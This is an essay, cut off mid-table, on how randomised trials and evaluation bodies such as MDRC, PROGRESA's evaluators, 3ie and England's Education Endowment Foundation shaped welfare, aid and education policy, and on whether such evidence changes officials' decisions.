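The comparison strengthened the case for random assignment because the survey data gave no way to tell which estimate to believe. Two expert panels, one from the National Academy of Sciences and one advising the Labor Department, had reached a similar view in 1985. They did not believe most studies that used comparison groups, including an evaluation, costing about $50 million, of the main federal job-training programme. MDRC constantly cited the panels and soon cited LaLonde too.

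Economists have argued about LaLonde's result ever since. *Comparing Experimental and Nonexperimental Methods* (Imbens and Xu, 2024) reviews the debate. In 1989 James Heckman and Joseph Hotz proposed tests to weed out the worst methods, but several methods could pass and still give different answers. Ten years later Rajeev Dehejia and Sadek Wahba came close to the trial's answer for men. They estimated each man's chance of being in the programme from his recorded characteristics, and compared the trainees only with survey members who resembled them. This required an extra year of past earnings, which they had for only 185 of LaLonde's 297 trained men. Jeffrey Smith and Petra Todd found that such methods still failed in the original sample.

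Imbens and Xu reanalysed the data with ten modern methods. When they compared only similar people, the methods' estimates mostly agreed with one another, but not always with the trial's. They also ran a placebo test, checking whether each method found an effect on earnings in 1975, before the programme began. A sound method should find none, but every method that relied on survey data found a large negative effect. Dehejia and Wahba's success may therefore have been partly luck. Imbens and Xu conclude that modern methods can give credible answers when they pass such tests. The methods passed in a study of lottery winners that had six years of earlier earnings on record, but few job programmes have data that good.

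### Winning over the states

Long before LaLonde published, MDRC had lost the money that made Supported Work possible. The Reagan administration ended most funding for social experiments, and MDRC laid off 45 per cent of its staff. But a 1981 law gave states more freedom to make welfare recipients look for jobs or do unpaid work in return for their benefits. Governors were eager to try this, and MDRC offered to use $3.6 million from the Ford Foundation to test their programmes. Each state had to cover half the cost of its evaluation.

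MDRC had no programme money to offer states. It spent two years trying to recruit some thirty of them, and eight joined. According to Gueron, it told welfare commissioners that the usual measure counted everyone who found a job, including many who would have found one anyway. It promised to answer the commissioners' own questions, such as whether a programme saved the state money. It pointed out that earlier trials had not ended up in court or in the newspapers. It also chose to act as if researchers agreed that random assignment was necessary, assuming that commissioners would not follow the economists' dispute about it.

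MDRC could not afford to interview all 28,500 people in the trials, so it measured employment and benefits from records the states already kept. Because the states wanted to know how their rules affected everyone, people could not opt out of random assignment. The control group did not receive the new services but was also exempt from the new penalties, and most welfare campaigners did not object.

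No state dropped out of the trials, although taking part hurt commissioners politically. They had gains of perhaps 5 to 10 percentage points to report, while governors elsewhere boasted of moving tens of thousands of people from welfare into work.

The worst fights came when California and Florida asked MDRC to test programmes that were meant to cover the whole state. These offered schooling as well as imposing duties, so being left out looked more like a loss. Opponents in California called MDRC's staff Nazis, and Florida's legislature nearly banned control groups. A shortage of money settled the matter in both states. The programmes could not serve everyone, and legislators came to see a lottery as a fair way to choose who took part. Don Winstead, the Florida official in charge, had wanted a trial because earlier studies of the programme contradicted one another and had damaged its credibility.

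### Evaluation as a condition

The federal government had leverage that MDRC lacked, because since 1962 the welfare department had been able to waive federal rules for states that wanted to experiment. By the early 1980s the department vaguely expected an independent assessment in return. Its officials and the White House budget office spent five years trying to turn this into a requirement for a randomised trial, and succeeded only in 1992. Like the drug law of 1962, the rule made permission depend on evidence, but a state had to produce it while its programme was running rather than beforehand.

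Gueron disputes the common view that the waiver rule caused welfare trials to spread. She led the organisation that relied on persuasion, which may have shaped her view, but the dates support her, since the most influential trials began before 1992. The rule did bring in reluctant states afterwards. It lost its force in 1996, when Congress replaced the old welfare programme with fixed grants and states no longer needed waivers to redesign their systems. The department kept trials going by paying for new ones on questions the states cared about.

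By then the early state trials had already influenced the Family Support Act of 1988, which required more welfare recipients to take part in work or training and expanded funding for such programmes. The National Academies' *Implementing Randomized Field Trials in Education* reports that outside observers agree the MDRC studies strongly influenced the Act. Erica Baum, who drafted the Senate's version, was impressed that ordinary staff in ordinary offices had produced gains in nearly every state. Evidence that some programmes paid for themselves also affected Congress's official estimates of the bill's cost.

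The law was based only partly on this evidence. The economist Henry Aaron thought that the findings mattered because they favoured measures that politicians already liked. The act also emphasised basic education, on the theory that poor schooling kept people on welfare, which the trials had not shown. When MDRC later compared counties in California, the most successful was one that pushed people to find work quickly. The welfare department then randomly assigned people in three places to a programme focused on jobs, one focused on education, or neither. The evidence favoured getting people into work quickly, and many states changed their programmes.

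### The Institute of Education Sciences

Schools were harder to study. A teaching programme may last for years, its real goals lie far in the future, and pupils in the control group still have lessons. At the National Academies' workshop, the education professor Anthony Kelly doubted that trials could work well in real schools. Congress nevertheless passed the Education Sciences Reform Act in 2002, which created the Institute of Education Sciences as the research arm of the Department of Education.

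The act gave the institute unusual protection for a body inside a government department. The president appoints its director, with the Senate's consent, for six years, longer than a presidential term. The director can publish findings without the education secretary's approval. The act also requires outside experts to review the institute's research and says its work must be free of partisan influence. But Congress still decides the institute's budget each year, and in 2025 the Trump administration cancelled many of its contracts.

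The institute set up the What Works Clearinghouse in 2002 to judge studies for schools that could not do so themselves. Its reviewers grade each study before looking at its results. A randomised trial earns the top grade, "meets standards without reservations", if few participants dropped out and they did so at similar rates in both groups. A trial that lost too many people, or a study that did not assign participants at random, can earn the middle grade, "meets standards with reservations", if its groups were similar at the start. Every other study fails, and the clearinghouse ignores its results. For most of its history, the clearinghouse then combined the studies of each programme that had passed into a rating, which ranged from positive effects through "no discernible effects" to negative effects.

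A study of a new reading course therefore fails if the pupils who took the course already scored far higher than the comparison group before the course began, however large a gain the study reports. Trusted grading of this sort is needed because of the exaggerated claims that Duflo and Kremer describe.

### What the null results did

Most of what the institute tested did not clearly work. In 2013 the Coalition for Evidence-Based Policy, a non-profit group that promoted randomised trials, counted 90 programmes and practices that the institute had tested in such trials. Of these, 11 had positive effects and 79 had weak effects or none. Critics nicknamed the clearinghouse the "Nothing Works Clearinghouse". The sociologist Peter Rossi had anticipated this pattern in 1987 with his "iron law" that the expected effect of any large social programme is zero.

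A useful programme can still produce a null result, because schools in the control group often use a decent alternative and some trials are too small to detect modest gains. Suppose a course's estimated gain is 0.1 standard deviations (the usual measure of how widely pupils' scores are spread), with a standard error of 0.08. The plausible range then runs from about −0.06 to 0.26. Because it includes zero, the result counts as null, even though many schools would welcome a gain of 0.1.

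Reporting failures helped evaluators build trust. Gueron says that MDRC published good and bad results alike, and that politicians on both sides came to treat its figures as neutral. Some officials wanted another trial even after a bad result. Gregory Coler's programme in Illinois did poorly in a trial, but he wanted another when he moved to Florida because he had seen how seriously the press and congressional staff took such findings. Most welfare trials also found at least small gains, which gave officials more reason to volunteer than an education official would have after hearing that nine programmes in ten failed.

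The effect on the programmes themselves is harder to predict. In 1988 politicians treated modest gains from welfare-to-work programmes as a reason to spend more on them, while in 1996 some took similar gains as proof that welfare needed a much harsher overhaul. The Federation of American Scientists' *What the Metascience Community Should Learn From the Federal Evidence Movement*, written by a former leader of the White House budget office's evidence team, says many policy leaders do not want to know whether their ideas have failed. The federation also describes a large trial that Congress ordered of private-school vouchers in Washington, D.C. The vouchers did not raise achievement, though parents were more satisfied and more pupils finished high school. The voucher programme continued, but Supported Work, which had helped single mothers find jobs, never became a national programme.

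## How development aid built evaluation bodies, 1997 to 2022

Supported Work lost its backers despite doing well in its trial. PROGRESA, a Mexican programme that paid cash to poor families, also did well in a trial, but it continued after the government that created it left office. PROGRESA became the standard example for people who wanted aid agencies to test their own programmes.

The programme grew out of a financial crisis. In 1995 Mexico's economy shrank more than in any year for half a century. The government already ran fifteen food subsidies, but some, such as cheap tortillas, helped rich and poor alike. Santiago Levy, an economist at the finance ministry, and José Gómez de León, a demographer, proposed paying poor mothers instead, on condition that their children went to school and the whole family had regular health checks.

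Payments started in August 1997 but could not reach every village at once, so the designers used the delay to run a trial. A lottery picked 320 of 506 rural communities to join in 1998, while the other 186 waited until about 2000. The lottery assigned whole communities, so all eligible families in a village got the same treatment. Researchers surveyed roughly 24,000 households across the two groups.

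The payments made the most difference to secondary schooling. Skoufias and McClafferty (2001), in *Is PROGRESA Working?*, estimate that secondary enrolment rose by 7 to 9 percentage points for girls, from 67 per cent, and by 4 to 6 points for boys, from 73 per cent. Almost all children already went to primary school, so enrolment there could hardly rise. Opponents had warned that giving money to women might expose them to more violence at home, but Savedoff and colleagues report that the evaluation dispelled this concern.

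### Surviving an election

Levy's team wanted outsiders to judge the results. The World Bank's economists were keen to take part, but a Mexican official told them that people would suspect the bank, which lends to governments, of promoting an agenda. The government instead hired the International Food Policy Research Institute (IFPRI), a research body in Washington that made no loans. By Levy's account, IFPRI was free to do what it liked with the findings. It also helped officials resist pressure to start payments before interviewers had finished the first survey and to admit the control communities to the program early, either of which would have damaged the comparison.

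In July 2000 Vicente Fox won Mexico's presidency from the party that had governed for seven decades. Mexican presidents usually reworked their predecessors' welfare programmes, even when both belonged to the same party. Before Fox took office that December, outgoing officials showed him the trial's results. The World Bank and the Inter-American Development Bank also thought well of the programme. Fox kept it, renamed it Oportunidades, and extended the school grants to the last three years of secondary education. By 2007 it covered about 5 million families.

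The evidence that the trial saved the programme comes mostly from people's recollections. Behrman (2007), in *Policy-Oriented Research Impact Assessment (PORIA) Case Study*, asked 33 people about this, and 25 said the evaluation had played an important part. But he had worked on the evaluation, IFPRI paid for his study, and several of the people he asked had worked for IFPRI or the programme. He also mentions a Bangladeshi programme that gave families food for sending their children to school, which a new government replaced in 2003 even though IFPRI had reported fairly good results. The favourable evaluation probably helped Fox keep a programme he was already inclined to keep.

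Mexico's Congress also passed a law in 2001 requiring evaluations of social programmes, and the government later created a council, CONEVAL, in response (Droggitis, 2011, *"When Will We Ever Learn?" Mexico and Britain Take the Question Seriously*). CONEVAL began work in 2006, and Mexico abolished it in 2025. It set the rules for evaluating federal social programmes and made sure each was evaluated every year. Six academics from outside the government held most of the seats on its board. An annual evaluation can check a programme's aims and management, but an impact evaluation usually takes longer, so the law did not mean that every programme had a trial like PROGRESA's.

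### A network of professors

Abhijit Banerjee, Esther Duflo and Sendhil Mullainathan founded the Poverty Action Lab, now called J-PAL, at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in 2003. It is a network of university professors who run randomised trials with charities and governments, and its staff help with the fieldwork and publicise the results. (It has since begun to support trials of AI tools too.)

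An early trial by Banerjee and two colleagues produced a disappointing but useful result. They randomly chose 21 of the 42 village education centres run by Seva Mandir, an Indian charity, and the charity put a second teacher in each. The centres opened on more days, but test scores stayed the same. Seva Mandir decided the second teacher was not worth the cost and spent the money on more promising programmes.

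J-PAL gave aid agencies skilled evaluators, but the agencies still needed a reason to pay for studies that would mostly benefit others. Professors' careers also depend on publishing in leading journals, which affects the questions they choose.

### The Evaluation Gap Working Group

In 2004 the Center for Global Development, a think tank in Washington, set up the Evaluation Gap Working Group to find out why good studies of social programmes in poor countries were so rare. William Savedoff, Ruth Levine and Nancy Birdsall chaired the group, and the Gates and Hewlett foundations paid for it. *When Will We Ever Learn?* presented its conclusions in May 2006. The members included Duflo, Judith Gueron and officials from aid agencies and development banks, all serving as individuals. Some strongly favoured particular methods, and others doubted that anyone wanted good studies.

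About 100 people came to the group's meetings in seven cities, including Mexico City, Cape Town and Delhi, and another 100 gave interviews, sent comments or answered a survey. Participants from developing countries stressed the need to train local evaluators. Many advised the group not to insist on randomised trials, because the best method depends on the question. One survey respondent knew of evaluations that agencies had filed away, often because the results threatened powerful people.

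Besides the public-good problem, the group blamed timing. An evaluator needs to set up a comparison group before a programme starts, but at that point the programme's managers are busy getting it running and the findings are years away. When they plan their next programme, they wish somebody had done the study. Even willing managers may not find the money in time. In Colombia, a cash programme called Familias en Acción started in some communities before anyone had collected data on how families were doing.

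The group's figures show that most agencies could have learned little from their projects. Of 593 projects that the Inter-American Development Bank was running in July 2004, 97 were reported to have data on the people they served, and only 18 (3 per cent) also had data on people outside the project. In separate work, the Center for Global Development asked leading experts to nominate great successes in public health. It had to drop 27 of the 56 nominations because nobody could document that the programme had made a difference.

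The group proposed a new body, which it called a council, with governments, aid agencies, charities and foundations as voluntary members. The council would have four core tasks:

- setting common standards for a rigorous study;
- having experts review members' study designs and finished studies;
- choosing the questions that mattered to many members at once;
- making small, quick grants to design an evaluation while a programme was still at the planning stage.

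A register of planned studies, training and a directory of researchers could come later.

The members could not agree on whether the council should also hold a common fund to pay for whole studies. Supporters said that without one, agencies would never spend enough on a public good, and that people would trust a study more if the agency running the programme had not commissioned it. Opponents preferred to begin with something smaller because they feared that the fund would take money from existing work and let agencies leave evaluation to someone else.

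The group also compared three ways to organise the council. A committee of agency staff would be cheapest, and a unit inside an existing organisation would cost somewhat more. The group rated both low for independence. It rated a separate secretariat with its own staff and board high for independence, but this option would have the highest direct costs.

### Two members object

François Bourguignon, the World Bank's chief economist, and Paul Gertler, the chief economist of its human development network, added a statement of reservations. They agreed that the world needed more impact evaluations but thought the report gave too little attention to whether anyone would use them. They wanted developing countries to be full partners in producing the studies. They also complained that the core tasks left out sharing information, one of the clearest cases for collective action.

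They also worried about the council itself. Organisations that already did good evaluations might find it a burden to submit them for review, and should be free to choose which services they used. A new fund might not bring in new money, and could become a bureaucracy with its own interests.

The chairs replied that they were "puzzled" because the report already covered these points. The report did call for partnership with developing countries, and nobody would have to join the council or submit anything to it. But Bourguignon and Gertler were right about sharing information, which the report had listed as a later task. Their point about use also looks stronger now.

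Both men were speaking for themselves, but the World Bank had a stake in the outcome because it was building its own evaluation programme. Levine and Savedoff recalled in the Center for Global Development's *Impact Evaluation* (2016) that the bank had delayed the report for a year with criticisms that were "at best confusing". They suspected that it wanted donors' money for its own programme, but admitted that they did not know its motives. This is only their account of the dispute.

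### From the council to 3ie

In 2008 the council was set up as the International Initiative for Impact Evaluation, or 3ie. When Levine and Savedoff introduced it in Alliance magazine, they listed paying for whole studies among its aims, so the supporters of a common fund had won. 3ie was also a separate organisation, a choice that put independence ahead of saving money.

Its members included both donors and countries that received aid. By March 2011, Droggitis reports, Mexico, Uganda, Pakistan, several European governments, the African Development Bank and the charity Save the Children had joined, and the US aid agency, USAID, had just agreed to. Britain's aid ministry had promised more than $21 million up to 2013, slightly more than the Gates Foundation. Spain did not join and instead gave €11 million to an evaluation fund at the World Bank.

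3ie awarded much of its early money through open competitions. Applicants had to explain how their study would separate a programme's effect from other influences, and how they would get the findings to people who could use them. Outside experts scored the proposals. In 2013, 3ie opened a public register where researchers could pre-register their studies, as the working group had suggested.

As studies multiplied, officials could pick whichever ones they liked. In 2010, 3ie began running a group that produced systematic reviews for the Campbell Collaboration, which does roughly for social policy what Cochrane does for medicine. That year Marie Gaarder, now 3ie's executive director, led the team that made the first evidence gap map, which covered farming programmes and nutrition. The team typed the data into a spreadsheet by hand. The map is a grid with a row for each kind of programme, such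 as home gardens, and a column for each outcome, such as children's growth. Each cell shows which studies exist. Empty cells suggest where to pay for research, and a cell with many studies may have enough for a systematic review.

### What the founders got

The founders got an independent organisation and a common fund, but not the broad support meant to finance them. Levine and Savedoff wrote in 2016 that 3ie depended heavily on a few committed funders and that the World Bank still gave it nothing. They wanted all donors to set aside 0.1 per cent of their annual spending for 3ie or a similar fund. Rich countries gave $106.5 billion in aid in 2005, and even at that level of aid the fund would have received about $107 million a year. Britain, the largest contributor in 2011, had promised a fifth of that sum over several years.

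Aid agencies were still waiting for one another to pay, as the working group had predicted, and a voluntary body could not require them to contribute. In a 2021 interview published by 3ie, Gaarder said her main worry was that funders had become less generous towards public goods.

Common standards also fell short. 3ie could impose rules on the studies it paid for, but agencies did not have to submit their own studies to it. In the same interview, Etienne Lwamba, a 3ie researcher who worked on systematic reviews, complained that there were probably as many ways of reporting results as there were evaluators. Such variety makes it hard to combine studies, and combining them was a large part of the reason for funding them together.

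The number of studies grew enormously. *When Will We Ever Learn … To Change Policy* (Shi, Zhang and Rozelle, 2015) counted the studies in 3ie's database that used a randomised trial or another accepted method in a developing country.

| Field | Studies, 1995–2004 | Studies, 2005–2014 |
|---|---|---|
| Health | 272 | about 1,330 |
| Education | 92 | 512 |
| Social policy | 84 | 649 |

*Breakthrough to Policy Use* (Kaufman, Glassman and colleagues, 2022) reports that the database held more than 10,000 impact evaluations by April 2022. Levine and Savedoff claim only that their initiative contributed to the growth and may have sped it up. J-PAL and the World Bank were also expanding their work in those years, and nobody can observe what would have happened without 3ie.

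### The dispute over randomised trials

3ie paid for several kinds of study, but critics still called its staff "randomistas". More than 700 people came to its first conference, in Cairo, where protesters attacked impact evaluation as a naive northern idea that ignored local conditions and treated people unethically. Evaluators answered the ethical charge with the argument MDRC had used in America, that a lottery is a fair way to share out scarce places.

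Lant Pritchett and Todd Moss, a specialist in energy and development, raised a different objection. If donors and young economists prefer questions that a trial can answer, they may neglect the ones that matter most, such as how to raise a country's growth rate. South Korea and China, for example, escaped mass poverty through decades of economic growth. A well-tested programme might raise the incomes of one person in a hundred by 10 per cent. If the country's growth rate rose from 2 to 3 per cent, after ten years the average income of the whole population would be about 10 per cent higher than it would otherwise have been, a total gain roughly a hundred times as large. But researchers cannot randomly assign growth policies to enough countries to test them.

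The pattern of research fits this complaint. Health, social protection and education dominate 3ie's database, while energy and transport have few studies. That does not prove crowding out, because nobody knows what the researchers would have studied otherwise.

Defenders of trials reply that the comparison assumes somebody knows how to raise a country's growth rate. Banerjee and Duflo argue in *Good Economics for Hard Times* (2019) that economists do not. Trials can also answer smaller questions within large problems. For example, researchers have tested whether audits or monitoring by local people does more to reduce corruption in development projects. Some programmes are also large, such as PROGRESA, which reached about 30 million people.

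Pritchett and Moss have a strong case against donors picking projects because they are easy to test. Their objection matters much less when a government will run a programme anyway and wants to know whether it works.

Angus Deaton, an economist, and Nancy Cartwright, a philosopher of science, doubt that trial results will transfer to other places. A trial shows what a programme did on average for the people who took part. Its effect elsewhere depends on local circumstances, and the average does not show which of them mattered. PROGRESA's payments could raise enrolment only where families had a school within reach and where poverty was keeping children at home. Even a dozen successful trials in places with schools would not show what the payments would do in a place without one. An official in another country therefore needs to know why the payments worked.

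Results vary by country and by who runs the programme. Shi and colleagues note that payments of this kind raised enrolment in most countries but did not get more Chinese pupils into high school. In 2020 the economist Eva Vivalt compared the results of hundreds of evaluations and found that programmes run by governments had smaller effects than those run by charities or academics. This matters because researchers often run the programmes they test. In trials of health and nutrition programmes in schools, researchers ran about 86 per cent of the versions tested and governments about 11 per cent.

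The usual reply is that results from any kind of study can fail to transfer to other places, and weaker methods add selection bias. Researchers can also repeat a trial in very different places. Banerjee, Duflo and others did so in six countries with a programme that gave very poor families livestock or other assets, training and some cash. The families were better off on average a year after the help ended, but in Honduras disease killed many of the chickens they had received.

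Mary Ann Bates and Rachel Glennerster of J-PAL proposed a more direct answer in 2017. They suggested that an official first set out the steps by which a programme is supposed to work, then use local data to check whether the conditions for those steps exist. Trials from elsewhere can show whether people tend to respond as expected, and a local pilot can show whether staff can deliver the programme. This approach is consistent with much of what Deaton and Cartwright say, since the trial supplies only one part of the argument.

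### Ten thousand studies and few decisions

Bourguignon and Gertler had worried that nobody would use the new studies. Sixteen years later Kaufman and colleagues, in a report from another working group that Levine helped to chair, concluded that impact evaluation was still not widely used in policymaking. Many studies left out information officials needed. A finance minister choosing between two programmes that both work needs to know their costs, for example, but only about 15 per cent of the studies in 3ie's database compared a programme's benefits with its costs, and that share had barely changed over time.

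Shi and colleagues asked officials at aid agencies, development banks and governments what had mainly driven a recent policy change. Of those who replied, 54 per cent named their own initiative, 23 per cent political pressure and 15 per cent impact evaluation. The researchers had sent out more than 50 questionnaires, but the percentages fit a total of only 13 replies, which would mean that two people named impact evaluation. When asked more generally, 85 per cent said they had acted on the results of impact evaluations. Evidence may therefore have shaped many decisions without being the main reason for them.

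The researchers also sent a separate survey to 40 leading evaluators, and nearly half replied. Three-fifths of the respondents said that policy relevance made a study harder to publish. One said he had little to gain from making his work accessible to policymakers, because his incentives were "set solely to publish academic papers in top journals". Another sent out findings only to "tick the box". The founders of 3ie had tried to correct the incentives of aid agencies, but many evaluators still worked for universities, which rewarded them for academic publications.

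## England's What Works centres and the tests of whether evidence changes decisions, from 2011

In 2011 the British government funded the Education Endowment Foundation (EEF), a charity whose findings were meant for schoolteachers rather than academic journals. The EEF funds trials of teaching programmes in England and tells schools the results. It looks for programmes that might help children from poor families, who tend to start school behind and fall further behind as they get older. The Sutton Trust, a charity that works on social mobility, set up the EEF with another charity, now called Impetus.

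### Money paid in advance

The Department for Education gave the EEF £125 million at the start, to invest and spend over about fifteen years. Because it already had this money, the EEF could publish findings a minister disliked without worrying about next year's budget, unlike an evaluator funded annually. It could also commit to trials lasting several years.

In 2022, about four years before the first grant was due to run out, the government gave the Education Endowment Foundation (EEF) another £137 million. It announced the grant in the Department for Education's *£200 million of funding announced to address the disadvantage gap*, promising that the EEF would continue for at least another decade. The EEF received a further £40 million in 2024–25 for work with students aged 16 to 19. According to its *Annual Report and Financial Statements for the year ended 31 March 2025* (2025), the EEF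 had about £197 million at the end of that year to last until 2032. That is about £28 million a year before investment returns, a little less than it was spending.

The EEF's trustees decide which projects to fund, and an official from the department attends their meetings but cannot vote. The two organisations are still close. The department provided about nine-tenths of the EEF's income in 2024–25, and in August 2024 the EEF's chief executive, Becky Francis, stepped aside to lead a curriculum review for the government. Ministers will also have to decide whether to renew the endowment again. An endowment protects an evaluator most just after the money arrives, and less as renewal approaches.

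### How the EEF tests a programme

A university, charity or company with a teaching programme applies to the Education Endowment Foundation (EEF) for money to run it in schools. The *EEF Annual Report 2024* (2024) describes the stages that follow. A pilot in 10 to 30 schools or nurseries checks whether staff can deliver the programme. An efficacy trial, in about 70 to 150, tests whether it can work under ideal conditions. An effectiveness trial, usually in 150 to 350, tests whether it works under everyday conditions. The EEF may then pay for a successful programme to expand.

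The developer trains the teachers, but the EEF appoints a separate evaluator from a panel of universities and research organisations to judge the results. The EEF publishes the evaluator's protocol in advance and every evaluation, whatever the result.

The advocates Pritchett describes would avoid a test like this. The EEF gives them a reason to accept it by paying to run their programmes and offering money to expand the successful ones to more schools.

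The EEF has published results that were awkward for popular programmes. Read Write Inc is a government-approved scheme for teaching phonics, the link between letters and sounds. Ferguson reports in *Long-awaited EEF phonics study shows ‘disappointing’ progress* that children who used it made one month more progress than their peers. Older pupils on a linked catch-up scheme typically fell at least two months behind. About 8,000 schools used the two schemes. The £1 million evaluation had run into serious problems, and the EEF urged caution about the findings.

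The Education Endowment Foundation (EEF) presents trial results so that teachers can read them without understanding statistics. It converts the effect on test scores into months of progress, shows the strength of the evidence as up to five padlocks, and rates the cost with pound signs. A trial gets more padlocks if it has a sound comparison group, includes enough schools and loses few pupils. The EEF's *Trial finds teaching six- and seven-year-olds to reason about maths…* describes a typical success. In a trial with 238 schools, teachers replaced one maths lesson a week with a session on how quantities relate to one another. Their pupils made one month's extra progress, and those eligible for free school meals made two.

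Months of progress are easy to understand but can make a result look more exact than it is. An effect of 0.04 standard deviations counts as no progress and 0.05 counts as one month, although few trials are precise enough to distinguish the two. A teacher who reads only the months and ignores the padlocks may therefore choose between programmes based on chance differences.

The EEF also publishes the Teaching and Learning Toolkit, a guide that summarises international research on approaches such as small-group tuition. In 2012, 11 per cent of school leaders said in a survey that they used it when choosing programmes. By 2023 the share was 70 per cent. The survey shows that the EEF became well known, but not that school leaders made better choices.

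By March 2025 the EEF had commissioned 436 projects, of which 226 used a randomised trial or a similar design, and more than 60 per cent of English schools had taken part in at least one. Such trials had been very rare in education. Loughborough University's *Uninformative trials and their causes* notes that only 3 per cent of the articles in eight leading journals of mathematics education in 2012 reported one.

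### What 141 trials could detect

Once enough large trials had been run, researchers could assess how informative they were. *Rigorous Large-Scale Educational RCTs are Often Uninformative* (Lortie-Forgues and Inglis, 2019) analysed 141 trials, covering 1,222,024 pupils, that the EEF and a US federal body within the Institute of Education Sciences had commissioned. On average, the programmes raised attainment by 0.06 standard deviations, or about one month's progress on the EEF's scale.

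The average confidence interval, the range of effects compatible with a trial's data, was 0.30 standard deviations wide. A trial that found the average effect would therefore have a range of roughly −0.09 to 0.21. On the EEF's scale, this range runs from one month of lost progress to three months of extra progress, so it would be little help to a head teacher deciding whether to buy the programme.

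In a comment on the Schools Week article *Most EEF trials don’t tell us anything, say researchers*, Lortie-Forgues disputed some of the quotations but confirmed that 55 per cent of the EEF trials in the analysis could not settle whether schools should adopt or drop a programme.

Larger trials would help, but the number of schools needed soon becomes impractical. The average trial has a standard error of about 0.077. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a true effect of 0.06, a trial needs a standard error of about 0.021, which is 3.6 times smaller. Because standard errors shrink with the square root of the number of schools, the trial would need about 13 times as many schools (3.6²), or 1,300 instead of 100.

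Schools Week reports that Lortie-Forgues advised the EEF to test programmes on a much smaller scale first, and to run a large trial only if a programme looks really promising. He also wanted large samples and more care to ensure that schools deliver programmes properly. The EEF's pilots already do some of this. A pilot can show that teachers abandon a programme after two weeks, but it is far too small to detect an effect of 0.06.

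The evaluator and the funder therefore need to agree before the trial on the smallest effect that would justify the programme's cost. If an expensive tutoring scheme is worth buying only when it adds at least 0.2 standard deviations, a trial with a range of −0.09 to 0.15 is enough to reject it. The same result would not settle whether to buy a cheap booklet, which might be worth its cost for a gain of 0.03.

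### The What Works Network and the Treasury

The government wanted similar organisations for other services, so in 2013 the Cabinet Office, which coordinates the work of government, launched the What Works Network. It brought the EEF and NICE together with new centres for subjects such as crime, local economic growth and help for young children. Others joined later, including one for homelessness and one for wellbeing, which has since closed. The Youth Endowment Fund, which tries to prevent violence among young people, copied the EEF's funding model. In 2019 the Home Office gave it £200 million to spend over ten years.

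Members of the network have different relationships with ministers. NICE is a public body whose recommendations the NHS has to fund. The crime centre is part of the College of Policing, the professional body for the police. Several other centres are charities or university groups that depend on grants lasting a few years, so they are as free to publish as the EEF but lack its financial security.

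The network's members mostly advise people who run local services. They cannot make a government department evaluate its own programmes, and departments were evaluating few of them. In 2019 the Prime Minister's Implementation Unit found that only 8 per cent of the £432 billion being spent on major government projects had a robust plan for measuring its impact.

In 2021 the government set up the Evaluation Task Force, a joint unit of the Cabinet Office and the Treasury, to improve this. When departments ask the Treasury for money, the task force examines their plans for evaluating what they will do with it, and the Treasury can make funding conditional on a good plan. This resembles the American rule that states had to test their welfare experiments, except that the condition applies to departments of the same government. In 2024 the task force also opened a public register of government evaluations,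 which makes it easier to notice when a department has not published one.

The EEF has no such power over departments, but its trustees can publish a result that embarrasses the education secretary. The task force's staff are civil servants who work for ministers, which helps them get an evaluation started but makes it hard for them to criticise the government in public if it ignores the findings.

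### Sending research to schools

The EEF also tested whether simply sending schools good evidence would benefit them. Two researchers had already found in 2006 that sending schools a booklet about inattentive and impulsive pupils improved the pupils' behaviour and teachers' morale. Posting booklets is so cheap that even a small effect could be worthwhile.

Lord, Rabiasz and colleagues (2017), in *'Literacy Octopus' Dissemination Trial*, randomly divided 12,500 primary schools in England into five groups of 2,500. The first group received a printed guide to improving reading, and the second received a magazine and regular emails about research. The third received a link to recorded conference talks, the fourth received free access to a website of step-by-step teaching guides, and the fifth received nothing. The materials began arriving in early 2015, and the researchers looked at pupils' national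 English tests in the summer of 2016.

None of the materials made a detectable difference. Each of the four groups scored 0.01 standard deviations above the control group, with a range of −0.01 to 0.03. The trial was far more precise than most of those Lortie-Forgues and Inglis analysed. It was very large, and it used tests that pupils were taking anyway, so nobody had to recruit or visit schools.

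A companion trial added some help with using the research. Lord, Rabiasz and colleagues (2017), in *Evidence-based literacy support*, assigned 60 schools to each of nine groups and 283 to a control group. Some groups received only materials, while others were also offered events, online seminars or after-school training sessions. Again, English scores did not improve in any group. A survey also found no effect on teachers' use of research, though too few teachers replied for this to mean much. More than four in ten schools did not engage at all with what they were offered. Staff cited a lack of time and inconvenient dates and places.

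The EEF concluded that sending research to schools is not an effective way to help them improve results. That is right if the aim is a gain teachers would notice, but the mailing may still have helped a little. Suppose 60 per cent of schools looked at the materials, a quarter of those changed their lessons, and the change raised scores by 0.1 standard deviations. The average gain across all the schools would be 0.015 standard deviations (0.6 × 0.25 × 0.1), which even a trial this large could not distinguish from zero.

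### Telling mayors about tax letters

Brazilian mayors have more power to act on research than most teachers do. In *How Research Affects Policy* (2021), Hjort, Moreira and colleagues worked with a national association of municipalities to find out whether the mayors would use research.

In one experiment, 764 local officials, most of them mayors, guessed how much a programme for young children would raise test scores in their own town. They could then exchange tickets in a lottery, whose prize was a trip to the United States, for the results of a real study. On average they gave up tickets worth about $36. After seeing a result, they moved their guesses roughly a third of the way towards the study's figure, though about a quarter did not change theirs. They trusted large studies more than small ones, but by less than statistical theory would justify. The researchers found no sign that officials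 favoured results that confirmed what they already believed.

The second experiment measured what towns did, because changing a mayor's mind does not necessarily change a policy. The researchers randomly chose 881 of the 1,818 mayors attending a conference in late 2016 and invited them to a 45-minute session on raising tax revenue. A local instructor explained that letters reminding people to pay their taxes had worked in several trials, and showed the mayors an example. About 38 per cent of those invited came. Between 15 and 24 months later, interviewers who did not know which mayors had been invited phoned the towns to ask whether they sent reminders.

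To avoid selection bias, the researchers compared everyone who was invited with everyone who was not, and attributed the whole difference to those who attended. The invitation raised the use of reminders by about 4 percentage points. Since 38 per cent of those invited attended, attending made a town about 10 points more likely to send reminders (4 divided by 0.38). In the control group, 32 per cent of towns sent them.

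The standard error on this estimate was 5.3 points, so the true effect could be from about zero to 21 points. The answers of mayors and tax officials implied effects of similar size, which makes it less likely that mayors were telling the interviewers what they wanted to hear. But the mayors may have responded to the advice rather than the research, and Hjort and colleagues acknowledge that a bare recommendation to send letters might have worked as well.

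### Cities that dropped what worked

*Bottlenecks for Evidence Adoption* (DellaVigna, Kim and Linos, 2023) followed up 73 trials that 30 American cities ran between 2015 and 2019 with the Behavioural Insights Team, an organisation that began inside the British government and uses psychology to improve public services. The cities had run these trials themselves, so they could not raise the reasonable doubt that a trial from another country might not apply at home.

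Most of the trials tested a letter, postcard or email. One tested whether a simpler letter would persuade more people to pay overdue traffic fines. On average, the new versions raised the share of people who did what the city wanted by 1.9 percentage points, from about 15 per cent. City staff had helped to design them, and the cities had dealt with any legal or political objections before the trials began. From March 2021 the researchers spent a year asking each department whether it had kept using the new version.

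| Trials | Share where the city kept the new version (%) |
|---|---|
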